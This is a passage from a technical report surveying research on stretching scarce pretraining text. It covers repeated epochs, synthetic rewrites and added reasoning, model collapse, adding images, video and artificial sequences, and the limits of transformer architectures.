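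|---|---|---|---|
| Their runs, usual weight decay | 0.023 | 0.065 | +0.047 |
| Their runs, strong weight decay | 0.007 | 0.020 | +0.002 |
| The 2023 study's runs | 0.003 | 0.008 | −0.010 |

The eight epochs could be harmful, useless or helpful, depending on which value of P is right. The highest value is hard to dismiss because it predicts a penalty of 0.014 for the 8.7-billion-parameter model's four epochs, close to the measured penalty of about 0.012. The uncertainty matters more for frontier models because the benefit of extra text shrinks as the loss approaches its floor, while the penalty in this law stays the same for a given number of epochs and ratio of parameters to text. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm their fitted exponents at frontier scale. A cautious developer could choose fewer epochs, stronger weight decay, or both.

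For subjects and languages with little text, the small experiments are much closer to real conditions. After filtering, one web dataset has about a hundred million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian text. The Stanford team tested its methods by further training an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics benchmarks. The standard recipe scored 30.6 percent with the same text and 39.2 percent with 73 billion tokens.

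The team calls this a 17.5-fold saving in data, but the comparison favours its method. Smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, an improvement the model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't get. Repeating the text added 1.3 points and the ensemble another 4.8. Stronger weight decay, which had helped a lot when training from scratch, didn't help here.

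## Experiments with synthetic text

Repeating a dataset shows a model the same sentences every time. A developer can also use compute to generate new text from the old, hoping the model will learn more from it than from another epoch.

### Rewriting, generating and explaining

The simplest method is to rewrite existing documents. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had models turn web pages into tables, tutorials, maths problems, and lists of questions and answers. One page for parents about sore throats in children became a table with rows for causes, symptoms, diagnosis and treatment. Most of the table matched the page, but the model had added advice to remove the tonsils if bacteria had caused the sore throat.

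A model can also write a new document from a short prompt. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, gave a model keywords from random web pages and had it write textbook chapters of about 450 tokens, often with exercises. A chapter for the keyword "glacier" might explain how snow turns into ice and then include an exercise on how far a glacier moves in a year.

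The third method keeps the document and adds worked reasoning. *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) gives the example of a one-line document stating that 890 is the largest whole number n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100. A model trained on that line can do little except memorise the number. The added reasoning, which is 1,054 tokens long, shows that dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10 leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900. The largest number that divides 900 is 900 itself, so n + 10 = 900 and n = 890.

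### Where new information can come from

When a model rewrites a page about glaciers, the new version can't contain a true measurement that was in neither the original page nor the model, except by luck. If the rewriter is stronger than the model being trained and was itself trained on more text, its rewrites can pass on some of that extra information. This helps developers who are catching up, but the developer with the best model has no stronger model to use.

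Compute can also make existing information easier to learn. The reasoning about 890 follows from the document and some algebra, so strictly speaking it adds no new information. But without it, a network has to predict "890" in one step, and the reasoning breaks that step into many easier ones. Rewriting may help similarly, by expressing the same fact in several forms.

An outside check adds information. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in one attempt out of eight. If a developer runs every attempt and keeps only the programs that pass good tests, the kept programs will be correct far more often than the model's attempts overall. RL uses checks like this to score a model's attempts, but most experiments on synthetic pretraining text don't use them.

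### Mixing synthetic and human text

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text came from Common Crawl. A model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic text by rewriting some pages in clear, encyclopedia-like prose, rewriting others as questions and answers, and writing textbooks.

Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, but a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. Textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss. A mixture with one-third textbooks reached a lower loss than plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while the loss for one with two-thirds textbooks remained higher.

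The researchers used about 400 of the models to search for the best share of synthetic text and settled on roughly 30 percent for rewritten text. The figure is approximate because they tested 20 percent and 50 percent but nothing in between. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5 percent in small runs and grew with scale.

Larger models didn't always produce better training text. Rewrites from a model with 8 billion parameters were more useful than those from one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse. The original web text was unfiltered, so rewriting may have helped partly by cleaning it up. Ordinary filtering might achieve some of the same gain with less compute.

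Kang and colleagues didn't count the compute that went into writing the synthetic text. Roberts and colleagues did. Their law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(f) + repetition penalty

where f is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. The repetition penalty is adapted from the one in Lovelace and colleagues' law, and it is zero when human text is plentiful. The main change is that the lowest possible loss now depends on f:

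E(f) = E₀ − λ₁ log(1 − (1 − ρ₁)f) − λ₂ log(ρ₂ + (1 − ρ₂)f)

A share λ₁ of the test text is more similar to the human training text than to the rewrites, and a share λ₂ is more similar to the rewrites. Replacing human text with rewrites in training raises the loss on the first part and lowers it on the second. ρ₁ measures how well the rewrites cover the first part, and ρ₂ measures how well the human text covers the second. The best mixture balances the increase in loss on the first part against the decrease on the second.

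The total compute is

C = 6ND + 4N_r·f·D

where N_r is the rewriter's size. Reading each source token takes 2N_r operations, and writing each new one takes another 2N_r.

The researchers first assumed plentiful human text and an outside rewriter, SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters. Rewriting a token takes about twice as much compute as training a 550-million-parameter model on it, but only 5 percent as much as training a 22-billion-parameter model on it. As a result, the estimated best share rises from under 10 percent at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32 percent at 10^22 FLOP, then levels off at about 33 percent at larger scales.

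To test the prediction, the researchers trained four 22-billion-parameter models on 76 billion tokens each. They measured loss in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens, and averaged it over 16 kinds of text.

| Share of rewrites | Average loss | Loss on ordinary web text (C4) | Loss on program code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.061 | 0.827 | 1.106 |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.828 | 0.694 |
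| 50% | 0.988 | 0.833 | 0.680 |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.874 | 0.698 |

The predicted share gave the lowest average loss, within 1.1 percent of the forecast, although the law was fitted mainly to runs with less than a thirtieth of the compute. This model also had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 kinds of text, with a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute. A model can therefore outperform the rewriter whose text it learns from. But the model trained only on human text already beat SmolLM2 on six of the 16, so most of the advantage comes from the larger network.

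### Whether rewriting still helps large models

A law published three months earlier gives a much gloomier forecast. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on human text plus either repeated or paraphrased copies of it. They used the same kind of effective-data formula as Muennighoff and colleagues, in which extra copies are worth at most R* times the original text. But they let that limit depend on the model's size and the amount of text:

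R* = K·(D/N)^ρ·N^σ

For both methods, ρ and σ are negative, so the limit falls as models grow and as text becomes more plentiful. Their fitted constants give these limits at 20 tokens per parameter:

| Model size | Most that paraphrases can add | Most that repetition can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 18 times the original text | 11 times |
| 600 million | 0.7 times | 4 times |
| 7 billion | 0.03 times | 1.5 times |

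Under this law, a model with 7 billion parameters gains almost nothing from paraphrases, however many are used. The last row is an extrapolation to a model 12 times larger than any in the study, and Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter run as evidence against it.

The two results conflict less than they seem. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis measured loss on documents from the same collection as the training text. On ordinary web text, the 22-billion-parameter model didn't gain from rewriting either. A third of its average improvement came from program code, and much of the rest came from social media and mixed web collections. SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of code and mathematics, which the human text in the experiment mostly lacked, so its rewrites could supply both.

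Results with better human text fit this explanation. When Roberts and colleagues switched to DCLM, a stronger web dataset, the estimated best share of rewrites fell to about 8 percent. The gain at that share was 0.006 bits per byte, compared with 0.083 on the original dataset. Rewriting with an outside model seems to help most when the human text lacks something the model can add.

### Stretching a fixed stock with an outside model

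Human text was plentiful in most of those tests, so they don't show how much a model can gain from a small stock of it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) reused the 200 million tokens of web text from the Stanford team's ensemble study. Their baseline, a 300-million-parameter model with well-tuned weight decay and number of epochs, reached a loss of 3.55. An outside model with 8 billion parameters then rewrote each of the 164,000 documents up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia.

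The loss fell to 3.41 and levelled off at around 32 rewrites per document. The researchers estimate that this is equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens each and totalled about 3.7 billion tokens. They helped as much as 96 million tokens of new web text, so it took nearly 40 synthetic tokens to replace one human token.

Joining all the rewrites of a document into one "megadoc", with the original at the end, raised the gain to 1.64 times. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting reasoning that led from each piece to the next raised it to 1.80 times. The advantage over plain rewriting was still growing at 32 insertions per document. Kim and colleagues think these formats let a model train for longer before it overfits.

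Wang and colleagues tested added reasoning with much larger models. They limited the human text to 10 billion tokens and trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 40 billion tokens each. They trained the first on about four passes through the human text and the second on about one pass, with each document followed by reasoning that another 8-billion-parameter model had written.

| Test | Four epochs of human text | One epoch with added reasoning |
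|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.7% | 30.5% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 4.8% | 12.9% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 53.6% | 70.3% |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 12.8% | 33.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam) | 5.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 16.6% | 32.6% |

These scores exaggerate the difference in knowledge between the two models. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. The first model scored half that because the test marked an answer wrong if the grading program couldn't find it in the output. So some of the gain probably came from learning to work through a question and state an answer clearly. But an improvement from 6.7 to 30.5 percent on school maths is hard to explain by format alone.

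Generating the reasoning also took a lot of compute. Producing enough for a 100-billion-token run took about 20,000 hours of chip time, while training an 8-billion-parameter model on that text took about 5,400 hours on newer, faster chips. The model that generated the reasoning had also been trained on far more text than the 10 billion tokens in the experiment. In a separate experiment on models that had already finished pretraining, reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked at least as well on most tests as reasoning from a 7-billion-parameter one, so a smaller model may be enough to generate the reasoning.

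*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 300-billion-token figure that people sometimes cite as the point where synthetic data stops helping. The paper studied fine-tuning, not pretraining. It used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and up to 4.5 billion tokens of maths questions that other models had written and answered. After training on the largest dataset, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.0 percent on MATH and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.3 percent.

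The plateau is an extrapolation to 67 times as much data. The fitted curves predict 80.9 and 81.6 percent at 300 billion tokens, with only small gains after that. They also predict that the smaller model will overtake the larger one by a trillion tokens, which is a reason not to trust them at that scale. Nobody had checked the synthetic answers, and the researchers expect checking them would improve the data.

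A smaller experiment in the same study is more relevant to a text shortage. The researchers started with 2,000 documents and generated up to 300,000 questions, or 150 per document. Models stopped improving when the extra questions were rephrased versions of existing ones. They kept improving up to the full 300,000 when a model wrote the questions by picking out concepts in the documents and combining them in new ways. At least in mathematics, the variety of the questions seems to determine how much useful training data a small set of documents can produce.

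### When no stronger rewriter exists

In all of these experiments, some of the knowledge came from an outside model. The leading developers will have plenty of compute, too little text, and no stronger model to do the rewriting. Roberts and colleagues reproduced this situation on a small scale.

They fixed the human text at 5 billion tokens and trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model size, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over the same text. To teach the rewriters to follow instructions, they used GLM-5.2, a much stronger Chinese model, to write example rewrites of 1,000 documents. The examples came to 7 million tokens, or 0.14 percent of the human text, so they could add little outside knowledge.

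Each model received between 3 and 24 units of compute, where one unit pays for one epoch of the human text. Producing a rewritten token costs 4N operations and training on it costs another 6N, so it uses as much compute as 1⅔ human tokens. With T tokens of human text and W units of compute, the model trains on

D = 3TW/(3 + 2f)

tokens in total. At 24 units, a model with no rewrites goes through the human text 24 times. If 71 percent of the tokens are rewrites, it trains on 81 billion tokens. About 24 billion of these are human text, which is a little under five epochs, and the other 58 billion are rewrites that it sees only once.

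The 3-billion-parameter model had these losses at 24 units, again in bits per byte:

| Training text | Loss |
|---|---|
| Human text only, all 24 epochs | 1.512 |
| Human text only, at the best point in the run | 1.241 |
| Rewrites only | 1.264 |
| 71% rewrites | about 1.165 |

At every model size, the best mixture beat every run on human text alone, including those with fewer epochs. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent at 3 units to 71 percent at 24. Human text is worth more per token, but the harm from overfitting grows with each repetition, so rewrites become the better use of additional compute. The tests included only six shares, and the fitted law gives a lower optimum at 24 units, about 57 percent.

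The best loss was still falling at 24 units, but only slowly. It went from about 1.169 at 21 units to 1.165 at 24. By the researchers' law for plentiful text, a model of this size would need very roughly 25 to 40 billion tokens of fresh text to reach 1.165, or five to eight times the stock it had. Repetition accounts for part of this total benefit and rewriting for the rest.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of rewriting. Roberts and colleagues tuned their training settings on a small run with fresh text and scaled them up, so the runs with many epochs may have lacked the strong regularization that makes repetition work better. Kim and colleagues tuned theirs for repetition and found a smaller gain, even with a stronger rewriter. Roberts and colleagues also didn't count the compute for training the rewriter, which adds one unit to each budget. The benefit varied by task too.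 On question answering, the largest model did slightly better with human text alone at budgets of up to 6 units, but mixtures were better on maths and code at every budget.

The rewrites were often poor. A rewriter with 1 billion parameters turned an advertisement for a geometry toy into a maths problem, and its solution included the errors 62 × 5 = 252 and 258 − 258 = 48. Training on text like this still lowered the loss, so the benefit can't depend on every rewrite being accurate. But a model can get better at predicting text while learning false statements, and the researchers didn't measure how many errors the rewrites contained or whether the trained models repeated them.

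### Model collapse

In these experiments, one model wrote text for one other model. If developers keep doing this, or if the web fills up with machine-written pages, each generation of models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. This can cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety. In the best-known experiments, which Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024, each model trained on the previous model's output. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) explains that models in this set-up gradually lose information about the original data.

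A simple example shows how errors build up when each model is trained only on the previous model's output. Suppose a "model" is only an estimate of an average, based on 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 10. Its typical error is 10/√100 = 1. The next model is fitted not to the measurements but to 100 new numbers scattered around the first model's estimate, so it keeps the old error and adds a new one of about the same size. After n generations, the typical error is √n. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise treats collapse as a random walk, in which a model's parameters drift a little further with every round.

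Now suppose every generation keeps all the earlier data and adds 100 new numbers. The new numbers make up half of the data in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on, so each new error counts for less. The typical error is then

√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.29.

| Generation | Typical error if new data replace the old | Typical error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
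| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.3 |

Variety disappears in a similar way. If a word occurs once in 1,000 words of training text, and each model writes 1,000 words for the next, the word has a 37 percent chance of being gone after one round and an 84 percent chance after ten. Once it is gone, no later model can learn it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as the end point of this process, when the model produces the same token every time. Keeping the original text in the training data guarantees that the word survives.

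Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same contrast. The error grew with every generation when synthetic data replaced the old data, but soon levelled off when the data accumulated. An error that levels off can still be harmful. In the example, the accumulated data end up about 28 percent less accurate than the original measurements alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites a similar finding by Kazdan and colleagues, whose models trained on accumulated data ended up worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* summarises research which found that adding new real data in every round works better.

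In practice, developers are much closer to accumulation than to replacement. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* also describes a mixture of real and synthetic data as the more realistic case. Developers can keep old archives of the web, and Roberts and colleagues left out pages from 2023 onwards to limit machine-written text. Rewriting also starts from a human document each time, which should limit how far the text drifts.

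Kang and colleagues tested one round of this at a larger scale. Earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues had found that even 1 percent synthetic data could cause collapse in a small model trained on children's stories. Kang and colleagues saw no such damage from rewritten text, even at much higher shares. They interpret the higher loss from textbooks as consistent with collapse, but the textbooks may just not resemble the test text. Because they tested only one round, their results can't show whether small errors would build up over many rounds.

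### Synthetic text in large models

Developers already use a lot of synthetic text. Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on textbook-like material written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of a later version, Phi-4, credited this approach with better reasoning but acknowledged a greater risk of made-up facts. Kang and colleagues also cite Meta's description of Llama 4, which was trained on synthetic reasoning between pretraining and RL. Roberts and colleagues call rewrites a standard part of pretraining datasets, and models wrote nearly half of the 17-trillion-token dataset mentioned earlier. These disclosures show that developers find synthetic text worth using, but not how much it helps, because developers rarely publish results for the same large model trained without it.

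The formula for dividing compute between human text and rewrites suggests what a frontier run might involve. The run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the previous section had enough compute to train a model with 40 trillion parameters for about eight epochs on 100 trillion tokens of human text. If 47 percent of the training tokens were rewrites, the model would go through the human text only 3.4 times, which is within the range where repetition works well. But a rewriter of the same size would have to produce about 300 trillion tokens.

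Nobody knows whether those tokens would be worth the compute. The largest run with a fixed stock and no stronger rewriter used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and Grok 4 used roughly 240,000 times as much. A frontier rewriter would make far fewer mistakes than one with 3 billion parameters, which should make its text more useful. But a frontier model may already have learned most of what a rewrite could make clearer, and the small gain on DCLM suggests that rewriting adds less when the human text is already good.

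## Experiments with images, video and other non-text data

Photographs, video and instrument readings hold information that nobody has put into words, whereas rewriting only reuses what people have already written. People can also always record more of this data. Whether it helps a developer who is short of text depends on how much of it there is, and on whether training on it improves a model's language and reasoning or only its handling of pictures and sound.

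### How much a picture counts for

To train a language model on images, developers first convert each image into tokens. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and divided it into a 16-by-16 grid, which gives 256 tokens. They sampled one frame of video per second, so a minute came to about 15,000 tokens. Other methods use from 32 to more than 1,000 tokens per image. The token count depends largely on the software and is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from an image, because neighbouring patches of sky or wall look much alike.

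Villalobos and colleagues converted images and video into equivalent text tokens to compare their quantity with that of text. One estimate is that an image contains at least about 3 text tokens' worth of information, while image encoders often use hundreds of tokens. They took the geometric mean, about 30 tokens, for each image and each second of video. At that rate, ten years of the world's photographs come to a few hundred trillion tokens. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, or roughly 300 trillion tokens in ten years (the paper reports 100 trillion, but its inputs give 300 trillion). If YouTube's 7 percent share of internet traffic is also its share of video, the whole web holds about 4 quadrillion tokens of video.

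Epoch AI estimated the supply differently in its 2024 study of the limits on scaling. It assumed that YouTube holds most of the world's online video, and counted about 10 trillion seconds of video and 10 trillion images. It converted each second of video and each image to 22 tokens, based on an encoder that needs only 32 tokens per image from a small dictionary, but considered anything from 2 to 290 plausible. The table shows the effect of changing this conversion rate tenfold, assuming 500 trillion tokens of raw web text, demand that doubles every year, and visual tokens that are as useful as text tokens.

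| Tokens per image or second of video | Visual tokens | Text and visual tokens | Delay to a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 44 trillion | 540 trillion | 6 weeks |
| 22 | 440 trillion | 940 trillion | 11 months |
| 220 | 4,400 trillion | 4,900 trillion | 3.3 years |

Epoch AI suggested that images and video might each add as much data as text, which would allow a training run ten times larger. But its central figures give only 1.9 times as much data as text alone, enough for a run about 3.5 times larger.

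After allowing for filtering, repetition and growth of the web, Epoch AI estimated that all media would total 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens in 2030. Its high-end example assumes models train on everything for ten epochs, which looks too generous for images. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* that a second pass over image data is worth 63 percent as much as fresh data, and a third pass only 23 percent. However often it is repeated, image data is worth at most twice its size in fresh data. Applying that limit to the visual data lowers the high-end example from about 24 quadrillion tokens to 11 quadrillion.

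Audio adds less. Epoch AI estimated that there are 50 to 100 trillion tokens of public sound that doesn't duplicate a video or transcript. Developers can also transcribe speech, but people speak only about 3 tokens per second, so 10 trillion seconds of video would yield at most 30 trillion tokens of text, even with constant speech.

### Early laws for mixed media

In 2023 Aghajanyan and colleagues compared the loss of multimodal models, which handle more than one medium, with that of models trained on each medium separately. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises their law as giving each pair of media a constant bonus for synergy and penalties for competition that depend on the model's size and the amount of data. Small models lose more from competition than they gain from synergy. Above a certain size and amount of data, which the researchers called the competition barrier, synergy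 outweighs competition.

This prediction was encouraging for anyone hoping to replace text with pictures at large scale, but it depends heavily on the form of the law. If the bonus stays constant while the penalties keep shrinking, a large enough model must eventually benefit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proposes a different law, under which a combined model can't improve with scale any faster than models trained on each medium separately.

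Shukor and colleagues trained 457 image-text models in 2025 to compare designs. Many developers use late fusion, adding images to a finished language model. In early fusion, or native multimodal training, the model learns from text and images together from the start. Early fusion worked better in small models, and the designs differed little at larger scale. Developers therefore don't seem to lose much performance by training on text and images together, but the comparison doesn't show how many text tokens the images replace.

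### Text loss when images are added

Several experiments in 2026 added visual data to a fixed amount of text, as a developer would have to do in a text shortage. Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus about 520 billion multimodal tokens. Adding raw video slightly improved the model's predictions on ordinary web text and slightly worsened them on a less familiar collection of notes. Adding captioned images worsened predictions on both. Doubling the training tokens by adding video therefore left language performance almost unchanged.

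*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), also from Meta, used much less text. When the researchers kept text fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images, language scores fell slightly. By contrast, adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved every kind of image understanding they measured.

The captions may harm text prediction more than the pictures do. Captions are short and unlike web pages, and Tong and colleagues found that text predictions suffered more when the captions differed more from the rest of the text. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) separated the benefit of the extra tokens from the harm caused by the change in the kind of training data. They estimated that, for predicting text, a token from web documents with both words and pictures is worth 0.77 of a text token, and a token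 from captioned images is worth 0.44. They then subtracted a penalty that grows with the share of multimodal data.

Their formula for a 300-million-parameter model shows how these effects balance. Suppose a developer has 34 billion tokens of text and mixes in the same number of other tokens from the start:

| Added data | Change in text loss |
|---|---|
| Fresh text | −0.046 |
| Documents with words and pictures | −0.013 |
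| Captioned images | +0.041 |

The documents help, but they contain a lot of ordinary prose, which may account for most of the gain. A developer who has already used that prose as text would gain less.

The order of the training data also matters. Liew and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed set of text and captions. Mixing the two throughout gave a text loss of 3.03. The loss rose to 3.16 when the models trained on text alone for a little over 40 percent of the run before adding captions, and to 5.85 when they used up all the text first. This increase in text loss didn't shrink in larger models.

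### Competition for the model's parameters

Khandelwal and colleagues fitted a law to 268 training runs on text, images and audio, using mixture-of-experts models with up to 8.3 billion parameters in total. For each medium they replaced the N and D of the Chinchilla law with effective values. Leaving out repetition, these are

N_eff = N·e^(c(1 − h))

D_eff = D·e^(Σ v_k·h_k)

Here h is the medium's own share of the training tokens, and h_k is the share of another medium k. A negative c means the other media take up capacity in the network. A negative v_k means medium k makes the target medium harder to learn.

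For text, c is −0.46 and v for images is −0.558. Adding one image token for every ten text tokens makes the model predict text as though it had 5 percent less text and 4 percent fewer parameters. With equal numbers of image and text tokens, those reductions rise to 24 and 21 percent. Under this law, adding images makes a text shortage worse. Audio had no clear effect on text, although images interfered strongly with audio.

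These coefficients probably don't apply to every design. The images came with captions, which seem to be harmful in other experiments too. Text and images also shared experts. Tong and colleagues instead gave text and visual tokens separate feed-forward layers (the part of the network that processes each token on its own) and found that this improved both. Khandelwal and colleagues warn that a different tokenizer or architecture could change the numbers.

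### The price at equal compute

A developer who still has unused text would want to know how much extra compute it takes to train on images. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models with up to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. At equal compute, the multimodal models had a higher text loss than the text-only models. The researchers estimated how much more total compute the multimodal models would need to match the text-only loss.

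The last column below, derived from their figures, shows how much text compute one unit of multimodal compute saves. A perfect substitute for text would score 1, and data that taught the model nothing about text would score 0.

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Extra compute to match text-only loss | Text compute saved per unit of multimodal compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 9.8% | 0.46 |
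| 0.3 | 16.9% | 0.37 |

By this measure, the multimodal data was a partial substitute, and it became a worse one as its share grew. Its captions and web documents also contained text, so the images alone may have saved less. Multiplying these rates by the supply figures above would be misleading, because Wu and colleagues used up to 1,536 tokens per image, while Epoch AI's estimate uses only 22.

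Training on images may have benefits that don't show up in the loss. When trained on the same amount of text, the models averaged about the same on 16 text benchmarks whether or not they had also been trained on images. But those trained on images did better at text-only questions about mazes and maps, and their lead widened as the models grew. This is good evidence that a model can apply what it learns from images to text, at least when the text is about space.

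### Pre-pretraining on artificial sequences

Some non-text data is artificial. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on computer-generated sequences that follow strict rules before it trains on text. Researchers hope that it will pick up general habits, such as keeping track of things mentioned much earlier. One kind of sequence, called k-Dyck, consists of many types of brackets, and every opened bracket must eventually be closed. Another comes from neural cellular automata, in which a small random network repeatedly updates a grid of symbols and the model has to predict the grids that follow. Researchers can generate as much of either kind as they want.

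*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier team's report that pre-pretraining on 164 million tokens of cellular automata cut a 1.6-billion-parameter model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) by 5.7 percent. In October 2026, Stern and colleagues reproduced a smaller version of that experiment and found a gain of 5.4 percent. They then changed the random starting values of the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. That change alone improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9 percent, and the advantage of pre-pretraining disappeared.

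They went on to compare the methods at equal compute in three regimes:

- With text limited to 100 million tokens, spending 1, 5 or 10 percent of the compute on artificial sequences gave a higher loss than spending it on more epochs of the text.
- With plentiful text, no kind of pre-pretraining significantly lowered the loss at any of three compute budgets, and none seemed to improve faster with scale.
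- In the overtrained regime, an 881-million-parameter model saw 50 billion tokens, or 57 per parameter. Replacing 1 percent of them with brackets or cellular automata improved neither its loss nor its average score on 22 benchmarks.

A few benchmark scores improved at the smallest budget with plentiful text, but an initial phase on ordinary web text raised them by a similar amount. The artificial sequences helped more clearly when the researchers added them without taking compute away from text. That gain appeared with 50 and 100 million tokens of text but was gone by 1 billion under the best starting values. Frontier developers have thousands of times more text than 1 billion tokens.

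The models also forgot the artificial sequences soon after they moved on to text. Mixing the sequences in throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve the text loss. The largest model had fewer than a billion parameters, so the sequences might still help larger models with some narrow skill.

### Scientific, sensor and robot data

Scientific data could end the shortage if only its size mattered, but most of it is noise or repetition. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that astronomy and genomics hold about 10^18 tokens, roughly a thousand times the stock of text. But people's genomes differ in at most 0.4 percent of their sequence, and Epoch AI thinks that removing duplicates would shrink biological data to tens of trillions of tokens. None of the experiments above tested whether training on DNA or telescope readings improves a model's language.

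Camera footage has a similar problem. If all the image sensors made in 2020 had recorded for a year, they would have produced about a thousand times more video than the web holds, but most of it would presumably show very little happening.

Some evidence suggests that general data can replace specialised data for robots. Tong and colleagues trained models to predict what a moving camera would see after a given action, and found that most of this ability came from general multimodal training, including ordinary video, rather than from recordings of navigation. This helps robot builders, who have few such recordings, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of text.

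### Whether non-text data can replace text

People who expect non-text data to solve the shortage can point out that all of these models are small by frontier standards. If Aghajanyan and colleagues were right, the benefits of training on several types of data together should outweigh the competition between them as models grow, and the widening lead on mazes and maps fits that prediction. Raw video did not worsen ordinary text prediction even when it made up half of the training data, and the supply of video can grow far faster than the supply of text. Much of what users now want from a model, such as operating a computer by looking at the screen, depends on vision. Progress on those tasks could continue even if language improved more slowly.

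The case against replacing text with images and video is stronger for language itself. Adding four times as many image tokens as text tokens made language slightly worse, and doubling the size of a training run by adding video hardly helped. The experiments with clearer gains used data that contained text. Repeating text is also a better option, at least at first. By the 2023 formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, after ten repetitions, one more pass over the same text is still worth about half as much as fresh text. That roughly equals the best rate in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, although overfitting could make the later passes worth less. Images and video are worth adding for the abilities they bring, but so far they look like a poor replacement for text that has run out.

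## Experiments with new architectures and more efficient training

Developers can also get more from the same training text and chips by changing the network or how they train it. Some critics think the transformer's weaknesses justify replacing it with a different design.

### The transformer's limits

A transformer layer has an attention part, where each token draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. For attention, the network computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then combines those tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query better.

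The total number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the text's length. In a standard layer that represents each token with d numbers, a token with n others before it needs about 4dn operations for attention and 24d² for everything else. The ratio of attention to other work is

4dn/24d² = n/(6d)

If d is 4,096, attention overtakes everything else at about 25,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it takes about 40 times as much computation.

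The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of this cache at about half a gigabyte per layer for 32,000 tokens in one common configuration. A model with 32 such layers would need 17 gigabytes for one conversation of that length, and over 500 gigabytes for a million tokens.

Critics point to two other weaknesses. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so anything it works out in a conversation is lost once the text is no longer in its context. It also needs far more text than a person does. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 150 million words, or 180 million tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 180,000 times as many tokens.

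### The critics' case in 2026

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up, AMI. A world model predicts how a physical situation will change, including in response to its own actions. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun argued that developers still have no fully self-driving cars, although any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours. He thinks language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the physical world is much harder to predict, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

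The driving example leaves out the roughly 16 years a teenager has already spent watching things move. LeCun's argument is also compatible with continued progress in code and mathematics, so it is mainly a reason to expect slow progress in robotics. In July 2026, Kimi, a Chinese developer, reported that its K3 model had designed a small chip and verified it in simulation during a 48-hour run without human help.

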